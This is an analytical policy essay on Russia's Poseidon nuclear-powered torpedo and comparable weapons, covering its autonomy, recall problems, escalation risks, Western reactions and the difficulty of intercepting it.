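Horowitz and colleagues' theory about insecure states and risky automation seems to fit North Korea better than Russia. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia has about 870 warheads on land-based missiles, 640 on submarine missiles and slightly over 200 at bomber bases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put North Korea's whole arsenal at about 50 warheads in 2025. North Korea's bombers are obsolete, and very few of its dozens of submarines can launch a nuclear missile. South Korea says openly that it plans to strike the North's missiles before launch if an attack seems imminent.

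One advantage of Haeil for North Korea is that it could leave from a fishing harbour, whereas Poseidon needs a submarine that takes a decade to build. Its targets are also close enough to reach on battery power, so it would not need a small reactor. Like Poseidon, it would pass underneath the missile defences that South Korea, Japan and the United States have built.

The case against it is at least as strong. One warhead is about 2% of North Korea's arsenal but less than 0.1% of Russia's deployed force, so North Korea has far more to lose if a drone sinks, strays or is captured. A truck-launched ballistic missile could reach Busan in minutes, while a drone would take a day and a half. A drone kept in port would be as exposed to a first strike as the port itself. North Korea could avoid that by sending drones out during a crisis, but it would then give up custody of nuclear weapons before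 deciding to use them, with no good way to call them back.

A dictatorship might find that especially hard to accept, although the fear of a coup that Horowitz and colleagues mention could have the opposite effect. A North Korean statute of September 2022 contains a hint of this. It provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces. Nothing connects the law to Haeil, and although its wording recalls Perimeter, it does not mention a machine. Standing orders to missile officers would satisfy it.

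North Korea's shipbuilding shows that most of its effort at sea is going into crewed vessels. On 14 October 2026 it fired two types of nuclear-capable cruise missile, possibly from its 3,000-ton submarine *Hero Kim Kun Ok*. South Korea's military traced one to a vertical launch tube and the other to a torpedo tube, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires strategic cruise missiles, possibly from nuclear attack submarine* (2026). North Korea's navy commissioned two 5,000-ton destroyers the same year. *Construction on North Korean nuclear submarine’s hull in ‘final stage’* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korean military intelligence judges the hull of a nuclear-powered submarine to be in the final stage of construction, though this judgment is based on pictures that North Korea released. A weak navy may have more reason than Russia's to want a nuclear drone as a stopgap, but North Korea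 is spending heavily to strengthen its navy.

### Bombers that keep their crews

An uncrewed bomber could carry several weapons, wait in the air and return to base, so Horowitz and colleagues' warning about recoverable nuclear drones fully applies to it.

The US Air Force's new B-21 bomber can carry nuclear weapons across oceans, and the Air Force asked for a design that might later fly without a crew. But General Robin Rand, who then commanded its bombers and land-based missiles, told Congress in 2016 that he wanted a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. The aircraft first flew in 2023, with a crew. Air Force leaders have not objected to the bomber's nuclear cruise missiles flying themselves to their targets, so they distinguish between platforms and delivery vehicles. Poseidon, as a one-way weapon that a crew releases, would be acceptable under that distinction unless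 it waited at sea for further orders.

Russia has been less firm in public. Anatoly Zhikharev, who then commanded its long-range bombers, said in 2012 that an uncrewed bomber might follow in the 2040s. He was speculating about an aircraft two generations away, so his remark is not evidence of a programme. The loss of a smaller uncrewed aircraft also suggests why Russia might hesitate. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70, a large Russian combat drone, over Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, and any nuclear weapon on board would have fallen there too.

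### China and the United States

Chinese engineers have described a nuclear-powered torpedo that, unlike Poseidon, would carry a conventional warhead. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported on the design, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, in which a small, cheap reactor would drive the torpedo at 30 knots for 200 hours, or about 11,000 kilometres. Near its target, the torpedo would drop the reactor on the seabed and attack on battery power. The design was a concept in a journal, with no sign that anyone had built it. China also paraded very large underwater drones in Beijing in September 2025 but announced no nuclear role for them. Either project could give China the skills to make something like Poseidon, but its growing force of land-based missiles gives it a quicker way to strengthen its ability to retaliate.

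Starchak reports that conservative experts in the United States have called for more nuclear weapons and that an American nuclear-powered underwater drone is also under discussion, but he names no programme or budget. Russia's argument for Poseidon does not apply well to the United States, because Russia has far fewer missile defences than the United States hopes to build, and American missile submarines can already strike Russian ports in under an hour. The best American reason to build a counterpart would be to trade it away in treaty negotiations. Starchak includes a similar argument from the retired Russian general Vladimir Dvorkin, who said it would be extremely difficult to bring Russia's systems into a treaty without comparable American ones.

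The US Navy once had a nuclear torpedo, the Mark 45, in service from 1963 to the 1970s. It travelled only a few miles and trailed a wire back to the submarine. Because the navy insisted on positive control, the warhead could explode only when the submarine's crew sent a signal down the wire. Poseidon's range rules out this simplest form of human control, because no wire could follow it across an ocean.

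### Russia's other new weapons

Putin presented Sarmat, Avangard and Kinzhal in the same 2018 speech as Poseidon, and added Tsirkon within a year. All four are so fast that their software has little to decide. Sarmat is a larger version of an existing kind of intercontinental missile, with enough range to approach the United States from the south. Avangard is a glider that separates from such a missile and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Hruby reports that it flew 6,000 kilometres at more than 20 times the speed of sound in a December 2018 test. At that speed, the flight would take less than 20 minutes. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile that a crewed fighter carries to high altitude and drops. Tsirkon is a cruise missile that Hruby expected to fly about 500 kilometres at five or six times the speed of sound, a flight of about five minutes.

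Missiles such as Kinzhal and Tsirkon turn to avoid interceptors, and automatic controls steer them, as in older missiles. Crews and commanders also use them like other missiles. People choose the target before launch and have no time to change their minds afterwards. Russia has fired both Kinzhal and Tsirkon at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and Ukraine has shot down some of each, according to The Kyiv Independent.

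### Is Poseidon the clearest case?

| Weapon | Time under way | Possible recall | Target selection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 57 hours from the Barents Sea to New York at 70 knots; over a week if slow | Physically difficult; no receiver shown | People, for ports; method for carriers unexplained | Late-stage testing |
| Burevestnik | About 8 hours from Vologda to Washington; 15 hours claimed in a test | Physically easy; no link shown | People, as far as anyone has shown | One long flight claimed; more tests in preparation in August 2026 |
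| Haeil | 41 to 71 hours claimed in tests | Physically difficult; no receiver shown | People, for ports; method for ships unexplained | Tests claimed in 2023 and 2024; no proof of deployment |
| Intercontinental missile | About 40 minutes | None | People | In service since 1959 |

Burevestnik is less like Poseidon than Haeil is. It would travel alone for hours instead of days, and it would do so in the air, where its owners could reach it by radio. The Snark did much the same 65 years ago. Haeil's longest claimed run is 14 hours longer than Poseidon's fast crossing, and it would not need a submarine crew to release it. But the evidence for Haeil consists almost entirely of state media reports of it circling in home waters, while Russia has built two very large submarines for Poseidon.

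Poseidon is therefore the best-documented example of a nuclear weapon meant to travel for days while the people who launched it cannot easily reach it. This makes it the clearest case of autonomy in navigation and endurance. It has not been shown to have more autonomy than an intercontinental missile in choosing a target, and people would still decide whether to retaliate with any weapon in the table. Perimeter comes closer to automating that decision than any of these weapons, though it is not a delivery system.

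## Does Poseidon make nuclear war more or less likely?

Poseidon probably has little effect on whether a nuclear war starts. But if Russia used it, the war could become harder to stop, because the warhead would still be travelling while leaders tried to negotiate. CLAWS, an Indian military research centre, calls the effect of Russia's new weapons on strategic stability "double-edged". Nobody has used a weapon like Poseidon, so the arguments on both sides rely on its reported design and on guesses about how governments would behave.

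### Too slow for a surprise attack

Poseidon gives Russia little extra reason to strike first. If Russia released it at the same time as its missiles, the torpedo would arrive days after them, and releasing it two days earlier would give the United States two days to notice. Its slowness matters much less in retaliation, since it could still hit cities that survived the first day of the war.

Warren concludes that Russia's new weapons strengthen its ability to retaliate without threatening America's. They are not accurate enough to make Russia much better at destroying American nuclear forces, and they add little to its existing ability to attack command posts.

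Poseidon might also make Russian leaders less likely to launch missiles on a false alarm. Former Soviet officers said this was the purpose of Perimeter. A Russian president who faced an uncertain warning, like the one in January 1995, could more easily wait if he trusted that Poseidon would reach its target later.

Some Western analysts nevertheless fear a first strike. Lemmer cites Joshua Portzer, an American naval officer, who argued in 2020 that a surprise Poseidon attack on Norfolk or San Diego could cripple the US Navy. In a 2019 companion paper to Hruby's review, Mark Melamed and Lynn Rusten asked whether Poseidon was a stabilising second-strike weapon or a "first-strike decapitation system", one that would kill an enemy's leaders before they could respond. *Technological Hype Of New Nuclear Delivery Systems* describes similar fears of a devastating attack that the West would not detect,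 but considers them exaggerated.

Geography weakens the decapitation theory. Washington is more than 100 kilometres from the open Atlantic, so a two-megaton explosion off the coast would not reach it. American land-based missiles are far inland. Poseidon could in principle destroy missile submarines in port, but those already at sea could still retaliate. The attack Portzer describes could do enormous damage to the navy without protecting Russia from the response.

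However, the argument from slowness holds only if Poseidon starts far away. One already waiting off Norfolk could strike within minutes, with no missile launch for American satellites to detect. A Russian researcher writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes two strategic uses for the weapon. Russia could keep it for a "deep second strike", or send several out "to patrol" to show an opponent its vulnerability. The researcher thinks a second strike fits Russian tradition far better. Patrols would remove much of the stabilising benefit, because the United States would have to treat every Poseidon it could not locate as a possible surprise attack.

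### How much reassurance does it give Russia?

Poseidon reassures Russian leaders only a little, because it can reach only coasts and ships, and Russia's missile submarines can already retaliate late in a war. In 2018 James Mattis, then US defence secretary, said Poseidon did not change the nuclear balance, because Russia could already strike American cities with missiles.

Horowitz and colleagues note that a nuclear torpedo would matter more against an adversary whose important targets are mostly near the sea. That describes South Korea and Japan better than the United States, so a working Haeil might do more for North Korea's deterrent than Poseidon does for Russia's.

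Reassurance can also encourage risk-taking. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that two countries certain that neither would start an all-out nuclear war might feel freer to fight smaller wars. Horowitz and colleagues mention that Poseidon could make the Kremlin more willing to take risks in this way. The effect would be hard to detect, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without Poseidon in service. Starchak offers some evidence that confidence has not made Moscow more cautious. He reports that Russian defence officials and experts believe they have an advantage over the United States and want to press it for as long as possible. If he is right, the new weapons may have replaced Russian fear with overconfidence, which is not obviously safer.

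### A ceasefire offer at hour 12

Poseidon's long travel time matters most in a limited nuclear war. In an all-out exchange, hundreds of warheads would explode within the first hour or so, and one more explosion at a port two days later would make little difference. The commentator Alexei Leonkov told Lenta.ru that Russia would use Poseidon only after its other strategic nuclear weapons had struck enemy territory. Lemmer reports that some analysts call it a "third-strike" weapon for this reason, and he thinks it offers revenge more than strategic value.

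But a nuclear war might stop before it became total. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, pointed out in Scientific American that plans for limited nuclear war assume escalation is not automatic (Carter, 1985). A long limited war would also require command and communications to survive for weeks or months after a major attack. In the scenario below they do survive, which is the most favourable case for a recall.

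Suppose Russia and NATO have each used a few nuclear weapons against military targets, and Moscow expects NATO to sink the submarine *Belgorod* within hours. Rather than lose the submarine's weapons, Moscow orders the crew to release one Poseidon in the Denmark Strait, aimed at New York's outer harbour. The torpedo travels at 70 knots. If it has a receiver, it rises every six hours to listen but cannot reply, and it continues unless it hears an order to stop.

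**Hour 0.** The crew releases Poseidon. There is no rocket flame for satellites to detect, and in this scenario American sonar misses it too.

**At hour 12**, Poseidon has covered 840 nautical miles and has 2,060 left. It checks for a signal, receives none and dives again. Minutes later, Washington offers a ceasefire. American leaders think they are negotiating about a war in which no American city has been hit, but Russian leaders know that Poseidon will hit one in a little over 29 hours.

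At **hour 14**, Moscow accepts the ceasefire and, if it can, sends a recall order. It must also decide whether to warn Washington. A warning would give the Americans 27 hours to move people away from the waterfront, send ships out and hunt for the torpedo, but it might also wreck the ceasefire, because Washington could take it as blackmail. Staying silent would preserve the ceasefire for the moment but leave New York unprepared.

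**Hour 18.** If Poseidon has a receiver, it listens again. From this point the outcome depends on the link:

| Time | Recall works | Recall fails | No recall link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 18 | Poseidon disarms and sinks, 1,640 nautical miles from New York | Poseidon continues | Poseidon continues |
| Hours 18 to 41 | Moscow does not know that the danger has passed | Moscow does not know that the danger remains | Moscow knows an explosion is coming unless Poseidon breaks down or the Americans stop it |
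| About hour 41 | Nothing happens | Poseidon explodes off New York during a ceasefire that Moscow thought it was keeping | Poseidon explodes as Moscow expected |

Moscow would not know for 23 hours whether a recall had worked. In some respects, an unreliable link could therefore be more dangerous than none. A government that had no way to stop Poseidon would have a strong reason to warn Washington while an evacuation was still possible, whereas one that had sent a recall order might persuade itself that the order had worked and say nothing. Leaders might also be more willing to launch Poseidon if they believed they could recall it.

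Delay during the talks would make a recall less likely to succeed. After hour 14, Poseidon could receive a recall order at only four more times: hours 18, 24, 30 and 36. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all four would fail about 6% of the time. If Moscow did not accept the ceasefire until hour 31, only one attempt would be left, with a 50% chance of failure. These percentages are invented, and more attempts would not help if the antenna had broken.

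A slower crossing would increase both the opportunities and the uncertainty. At 20 knots, Poseidon would arrive five and a half days after the ceasefire offer. If it had a receiver, it could listen 22 times on the way. Otherwise, the extra days would help only if Moscow told Washington about the torpedo.

Launching Poseidon commits Russia as early as launching a ballistic missile does, but the destruction comes much later. A ballistic missile launched at hour 0 would have destroyed New York long before the offer. The city would be no better off, but both governments would know at hour 12 what had happened. Missiles still aboard a crewed submarine would be safer, because Moscow could threaten New York with them throughout the talks and then not fire.

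### Loss, hacking and wrong targets

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody intended, such as a weapon going out of control. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act that crosses an opponent's red line without the attacker realising it.

Most losses of a Poseidon would probably be radiation accidents and would not lead to war. The reactor has to be small enough to fit inside the torpedo, so it probably has little shielding. Lemmer cites a 2021 CNN interview in which Norway's intelligence chief said he was "ecologically worried" and that radiological accidents had already happened. Such accidents are serious for people and fisheries in the Arctic, but a damaged reactor on the seabed would not look like an attack.

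An accidental Poseidon explosion near a coast would make nuclear war more likely. The United States could not trace it to a launch site, as it could with a missile, and would have little reason to believe a Russian claim that the weapon had malfunctioned. In peacetime the two governments would have time to talk, since one explosion would not stop the United States from retaliating later. But during a crisis, American leaders might assume that more Poseidons were on their way.

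Hackers could produce the same situation deliberately, for example by installing harmful software before the voyage. The experts who met at the Atlantic Council thought Poseidon would be invulnerable to American cyberattacks because it does not use satellite navigation, according to Kroenig and colleagues, but that protects it only from false satellite signals. Michael Petersen of the Center for Naval Analyses suggests that Poseidon might trail a wire at the surface to receive targeting information, according to Newstalk ZB, a New Zealand radio station. If it does, an attacker could try to send false instructions, though strong encryption would make this very difficult and nobody has reported an attempt.

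Participants in the workshop also expected poor accuracy. One joked that a Poseidon aimed at the American east coast would hit "somewhere between Charleston, SC and Charlestown, MA", which are about 1,300 kilometres apart. Even an airliner's navigation system would be much more accurate than that over a two-day crossing. But a Poseidon that went badly off course, or miscalculated its position after a fault, could still explode off Canada or Bermuda, a British territory.

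A Poseidon that hit its intended target could still harm a neighbouring country. San Diego's harbour is less than 20 kilometres from Mexico, so a north wind could carry fallout across the border. Better software would not prevent this, because the harm comes from the warhead and the choice of target.

### Pressure to attack the carrier submarines

An American commander could stop all six of a carrier submarine's Poseidons by sinking the submarine before it released them, but afterwards would have to find six fast torpedoes on different routes. The United States would therefore have a reason to attack early, and Russian leaders who expected this would have a reason to release the weapons early, as in the ceasefire scenario.

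Horowitz and colleagues doubt that any country could soon destroy a whole fleet of missile submarines at once. Its navy would have to detect, identify and track each boat and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days, and do this for every boat almost simultaneously. Two Poseidon carriers would be much easier to destroy, especially if both have to leave from known ports. According to CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability*, methods of finding submarines are improving, but submarines are also becoming quieter.

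Even so, destroying both submarines would not make the United States much safer, because Russia would still have about 1,500 warheads on its missiles. A planned attack on the submarines at the start of a crisis would not be worth the risk.

An attack on *Belgorod* during a conventional war is more likely. NATO would have good reason to hunt the submarine if it was threatening undersea cables, and a crew that sank it might think of it mainly as a spy submarine, while Moscow might see the sinking as an attack on its nuclear forces. Russia's published nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to attacks on important military facilities if their loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate. This would be a clear case of inadvertent escalation, caused by using the same submarine for spying and for carrying nuclear weapons rather than by Poseidon's software.

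### Nuclear use at sea

Russian leaders might consider an attack on an aircraft carrier a limited use of nuclear weapons, because it would kill few civilians and leave NATO territory untouched. In an article for the US Army War College, Warren writes that such a strike might appeal to them because a single weapon able to get past defences could replace a large salvo, so an opponent would be less likely to mistake the strike for the start of a much bigger attack.

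This reasoning fits Poseidon badly because Warren has low-yield weapons in mind. An American carrier group has more than 6,000 people aboard, and a two-megaton warhead would be by far the most powerful ever used in war. Washington would also have few equivalent targets, since Russia's only aircraft carrier has been out of service for years. An American president who wanted to respond in kind might choose a naval base on Russian soil, and Moscow would then regard the United States as the side that had escalated.

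Horowitz and colleagues suggest that fear of nuclear use at sea might make the United States and its allies more cautious in a crisis. They also suggest that Washington might instead promise a similar response, which would make nuclear exchanges more plausible. Either effect would require Washington to believe that Poseidon could hit a moving carrier, which Russia has not shown.

Another problem is that Putin claims Poseidon can carry a conventional warhead. An American crew that heard one approaching could not tell whether it was nuclear and would have to assume it was. Unannounced tests of Poseidon carry a similar risk, whereas governments, Starchak notes, have long treated tests of intercontinental missiles as routine.

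### Why this is not machine-speed escalation

The usual fear about military automation is that events will move too fast. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has said that algorithms will make decisions faster than people and push fighting to "machine speed". Two sides' automated systems could respond to each other in turn before anyone had time to intervene. Something similar happened in the American stock market in May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse in share prices and a partial recovery within about half an hour.

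Nuclear early warning has a related problem. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. He correctly judged it a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the computer displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although its sensors had only measured flashes of light. More time, or a display that showed what the sensors had actually measured, would have made his decision easier.

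In the ceasefire scenario, leaders have more than a day to think, consult allies and change their minds, but they may have no way to act on what they decide. The danger is that they commit early and then lose contact with the torpedo. A Poseidon that followed a fixed route would also not respond to the enemy's automated systems, so it could not take part in a rapid exchange of reactions.

The two dangers could still reinforce each other. Horowitz and colleagues expect a government that fears a very fast disarming attack to put its forces on higher alert or let field commanders launch on their own authority. If Russia did either with its Poseidon carriers, a crew that feared an attack at machine speed could release a weapon that takes days to arrive.

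If Russia deploys Poseidon, it will show that a nuclear state is willing to let a warhead travel for days with little or no human contact, but not that Russia trusts software to interpret a warning or choose a response, which are the functions that matter in machine-speed escalation. The two problems also need different remedies. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch would not restrict Poseidon, because people would already have ordered its launch.

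### Which risks come from autonomy?

Putting a crew aboard Poseidon would reduce some of its risks but not others. A crew could notice a navigation fault, or hear about a ceasefire on an ordinary radio broadcast and turn back. It could do nothing about fallout or make an attack on a carrier group less provocative. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the risk of a strike after a ceasefire more to Poseidon's long journey than to automation. That is mostly right, but without a crew, no one is left who could correct a failure of communication.

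| Risk | Main source | What designers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion after a ceasefire | Long journey and poor communication, made worse by having no crew | Add a recall link and a way to confirm that it worked |
| Malfunction or navigation error | Autonomy in navigation and reactor control | Keep the warhead unarmed until late in the voyage, and disarm it if the position is too uncertain |
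| Hacking | Software, and a receiver if there is one | Use stronger codes and inspect the software before loading |
| Attack on the wrong ship | Autonomy in target selection, if Russia has added it | Restrict Poseidon to fixed coordinates |
| Early attack on a carrier submarine | A small fleet and *Belgorod*'s second job | Very little in the torpedo itself |
| Nuclear use at sea | Doctrine and yield | Very little, and a smaller warhead might make use more tempting |
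| Fallout in another country | Yield and choice of target | Use a smaller warhead |
| Alarm about tests or conventional versions | Secrecy | Very little, though Russia could announce its tests |

Confirming a recall may be easier than it seems, because Poseidon has to stay silent only while it is still attacking. After accepting a recall order and disarming its warhead, it could release a small buoy to send a coded message by satellite, and then sink. Moscow could then tell Washington at hour 18, instead of both governments waiting until hour 41. If no message came, Moscow would know it had to give a warning.

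Every such safeguard would make Poseidon slightly less certain to reach its target, and so less reassuring to Russian leaders. But Russia could accept that, because its missiles already provide most of its deterrent. A few Poseidons that disarmed themselves by mistake would weaken that deterrent very little, while one that failed to stop could destroy a port after a war had ended.

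## How have Western governments and navies responded?

Western governments have treated Poseidon as a real weapon since early 2018, but none is known to have built a defence specifically against it. Their navies would rely on the ships, aircraft and sensors they already use to hunt submarines.

### American assessments

The Pentagon published its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review on 2 February, four weeks before Putin presented the weapon. The review used the phrase "undersea autonomous torpedo", and Covert Shores points out that its chart of Russian delivery systems also listed "Status-6 AUV" (autonomous underwater vehicle) alongside missiles. The Pentagon did not explain which functions were autonomous or propose a defence against the torpedo. It asked for a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a nuclear cruise missile for the navy, and justified both mainly by pointing to Russia's shorter-range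 nuclear weapons.

Defense Secretary James Mattis played down Poseidon in March 2018, after Putin's speech. He told reporters that Russia's new weapons were still years from service and that he saw no need to change America's deterrent because of them. He was right about the timing, since Poseidon is still in testing more than eight years later. His larger point was that Russia could already destroy coastal cities with missiles, which is true whether or not Poseidon works.

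Later American policy documents contain less about the weapon. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review referred to "several novel nuclear-capable systems" without naming Poseidon. The Trump administration's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 included undersea capabilities in a short list of things Russia could use against American territory. American intelligence agencies have followed the programme more closely than these documents suggest, counting its trials and estimating when it would enter service. The wording may be vague because officials think Poseidon is unimportant, or because they don't want Russia to learn how much they know.

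### Norway, Britain and NATO

Norway is close to the Arctic waters where Russia tests Poseidon, and Nilsen notes that its intelligence service has publicly warned about Russia's new nuclear weapons technology. In 2021 the service's chief spoke of being "ecologically worried", referring more to accidents than to attacks. NATO's public language is more general. At their 2021 summit, allied leaders accused Russia of pursuing "novel and destabilising weapons". In October 2022 the Italian newspaper La Repubblica reported that NATO had confidentially warned its members that *Belgorod* was at sea, perhaps to test Poseidon.

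When *Khabarovsk* first put to sea in August 2026, the most prominent reactions came from newspapers. *Isplovila je 'podmornica sudnjeg dana'* (Perković, 2026), an article in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, cited military experts who thought defence against Poseidon was futile in practice. *Daily Mail указала на неготовность Британии противостоять российским подлодкам* (Захарова, 2026), a report on the Russian state news site Vesti, said the British tabloid had written that Britain was badly prepared and that Poseidon could cause a radioactive tsunami. Russian state television had earlier helped to spread the tsunami story, so Vesti was partly presenting Russian propaganda as British fear.

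The criticism of Britain's readiness has better support. In October 2026, a parliamentary committee found a "serious anti-submarine warfare gap" in the Royal Navy (Ruitenberg, 2026, *UK’s Royal Navy has ‘serious’ anti-submarine warfare gap, committee finds*). The committee was concerned with Russian submarines and underwater sabotage in general, but Britain would need the same forces to follow a Poseidon carrier through the North Atlantic.

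### Trump's order to resume nuclear testing

Putin announced the flight of the Burevestnik missile on 26 October 2025 and the Poseidon test on 29 October. When reporters asked Trump about the missile on 27 October, he said that Putin should be ending the war in Ukraine instead of testing missiles, and that the United States had a nuclear submarine off Russia's coast. On the evening of 29 October, Washington time, he posted that "because of other countries testing programs" he had told the Department of War, his new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The American Institute of Physics reproduced the post in its science policy news.

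It was not clear what kind of test Trump meant. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and the Department of Energy, not the military, is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, noted that some people feared a return to nuclear explosions while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. The military already tests those, and a week after the post it launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California, as it does regularly.

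Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 2 November that Trump's order concerned "system tests" with "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Engineers use such tests to check parts of a weapon without starting a nuclear chain reaction.

By February 2026 State Department officials were giving a different explanation. Thomas DiNanno, who had linked the Nyonoksa explosion to a nuclear-powered cruise missile, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Trump had been referring to small nuclear tests by Russia and China. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes his speech. The United States counts any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction as a nuclear test, however small. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of small tests that break this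 standard, and it has raised similar concerns about China. Russia and China say that they, too, have stopped testing, but neither has specified what it counts as a test, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research centre. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States "will return to testing" but not with explosions in the multi-megaton range, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*.

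*Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw was still talking about preparations in August 2026 and justified them by citing suspected secret tests in China. On 30 September, American scientists set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of hidden tests. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground chamber, where less of the shock passes into the rock. The United States accuses China of doing this in June 2020, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that, according to American officials, an international monitoring station picked up the seismic signal.

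Members of Congress introduced bills against explosive testing within days of Trump's order, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution supporting the worldwide halt in testing. Specialists quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests. Those countries would learn more from testing than the United States, which already has data from more than a thousand explosions. In November 2025 Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests, though his spokesman said this was not an order to begin preparing. In September 2026 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called Trump's order a direct threat to the halt and said Russia was still observing it, according to the state outlet RT.

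### How much did Poseidon have to do with it?

The best evidence that Poseidon influenced Trump is the timing of his announcement, which followed Russia's tests of the underwater drone and the cruise missile (Fortune, 2025). Starchak cites it as a sign that Washington had noticed Russia's new weapons. Trump may also have confused testing a nuclear-powered vehicle with testing a nuclear warhead.

But the idea of resuming tests was much older. During Trump's first term, officials discussed new underground explosions and ordered that preparations take as little as six months instead of years, according to The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing*. In 2023, Project 2025, a conservative plan for his second term, called for immediate readiness to test. In the October post, Trump complained that China's arsenal would match America's within five years. By October 2026, his administration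 was seeking visits to Chinese nuclear sites in exchange for visits to American ones, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

DiNanno gave his explanation more than three months after the post, so officials may have come up with it later to make sense of a loosely worded order. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, also from February 2026, still described the meaning of "equal basis" as unclear. A warhead test would be an odd response to Poseidon, because Russia had tested the vehicle's launch and reactor, and an American nuclear explosion would not help the US Navy stop a torpedo or build one. The two Russian announcements probably affected when Trump posted, but rivalry with China and long-standing suspicion of Russian testing explain the policy much better.

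### Stopping Poseidon before its release

The best time to stop Poseidon is before it leaves its carrier submarine. Western governments would begin by watching the few ports that can handle the weapon. Satellites might photograph the loading of a 24-metre torpedo, unless Russia did it under a roof. The movements of test ships also give warning. In November 2022 American officials told CNN that they had watched *Belgorod* and other vessels travel to an Arctic testing area and return without testing the weapon, perhaps because of technical problems. A wartime departure would be harder to spot, since the submarine would not need support ships and its crew would try to hide.

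Once a carrier submarine left port, an American or British attack submarine could try to follow it. The follower would stay behind the carrier, where the carrier's sonar is least effective because of its own noise, and would listen without sending out sound pulses. It might have to do this for weeks and then hand over to another submarine without losing contact. Navies often need about three submarines to keep one at sea, so following two carriers continuously could occupy six, which is about as many attack submarines as the Royal Navy has. In Covert Shores, Sutton expects Poseidon to significantly change American and British submarine forces' priorities.

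A captain following a submarine that carries Poseidon would still need permission to sink it, and sinking it would risk escalation. Russia could also keep these submarines in the Barents Sea, under the protection of its own ships and aircraft.

### Finding and catching it afterwards

The US Navy began laying hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the Atlantic seabed in the 1950s. Cables connect them to stations on land, where operators compare the times at which a sound reaches different hydrophones to calculate where it came from. Operators would have a good chance of hearing Poseidon at high speed but might miss it at low speed. The calculated position would also be out of date, because sound takes about five and a half minutes to travel 500 kilometres through seawater, and Poseidon would cover 12 kilometres in that time at 70 knots. Operators could still estimate its current position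 if it kept to a steady course.

Aircraft would then search that area. The main Western patrol aircraft is the American P-8A, which by coincidence is also named Poseidon. Its crew drops buoys that lower microphones into the water and radio back what they pick up. The aircraft flies at about six times the torpedo's reported top speed, so it can easily get ahead.

Getting ahead is essential because most torpedoes are slower than Poseidon is supposed to be. Let *u* be Poseidon's speed, *v* the interceptor's speed, and θ the angle between Poseidon's course and the straight line from Poseidon to the interceptor. Poseidon moves across that line at *u* sin θ, and the interceptor must at least match this sideways movement to meet it. A slower interceptor can therefore succeed only if it starts in front of Poseidon and

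sin θ ≤ *v*/*u*

The table shows how far from straight ahead an interceptor could start, assuming that it has enough range and that Poseidon does not turn:

| Interceptor's speed | Poseidon at 70 knots | Poseidon at 56 knots | Poseidon at 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 knots (a light torpedo dropped by aircraft) | 35° | 46° | Any direction |
| 55 knots (reported for the American Mk 48) | 52° | 79° | Any direction |
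| 80 knots (reported for the British Spearfish) | Any direction | Any direction | Any direction |

Poseidon may also run too deep for existing torpedoes. Navies keep their torpedoes' maximum depths secret, but published estimates for the Mk 48 and Spearfish are around 800 to 900 metres, slightly short of Poseidon's reported 1,000. In a head-on attack, a 55-knot torpedo and a 70-knot Poseidon would approach each other at 64 metres a second, so if the torpedo's sonar detected Poseidon at 1.5 kilometres, it would have 23 seconds to steer into it. Sutton judges that speed and depth together make Poseidon "almost untouchable" for existing weapons.

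Some Russian commentators, including former officers, have criticised Poseidon as so noisy and slow that an enemy could intercept it, according to Kroenig and colleagues. Their criticism fits a slow crossing better than a fast one, because any modern torpedo could catch a Poseidon travelling at 20 knots if the water were shallow enough and defenders had heard it.

Near New York, Poseidon would have to cross the shallow continental shelf, where it could not dive too deep for ordinary torpedoes to reach. The crossing would take at least 45 minutes even at top speed. On the shelf, defenders could lay the torpedo-armed mines that Sutton suggests. If the warhead exploded on the outer shelf, the blast would not reach the city, though fallout might.

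### What new programmes add

The US Navy tried to build a torpedo that destroys other torpedoes. It installed the system on five aircraft carriers to protect them from ordinary torpedoes, but gave up in 2018 and began to remove it. During the Cold War, the Navy had nuclear depth bombs, which could have destroyed a deep target without a direct hit. It retired them by the early 1990s, and using one against Poseidon would mean setting off a nuclear explosion at sea.

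Western navies have faced a fast, deep-diving target before. The Soviet Alfa-class submarines of the 1970s could exceed 40 knots, and the United States responded with an improved Mk 48 torpedo and Britain with the Spearfish. Both took years to develop, and countering Poseidon would require a larger improvement.

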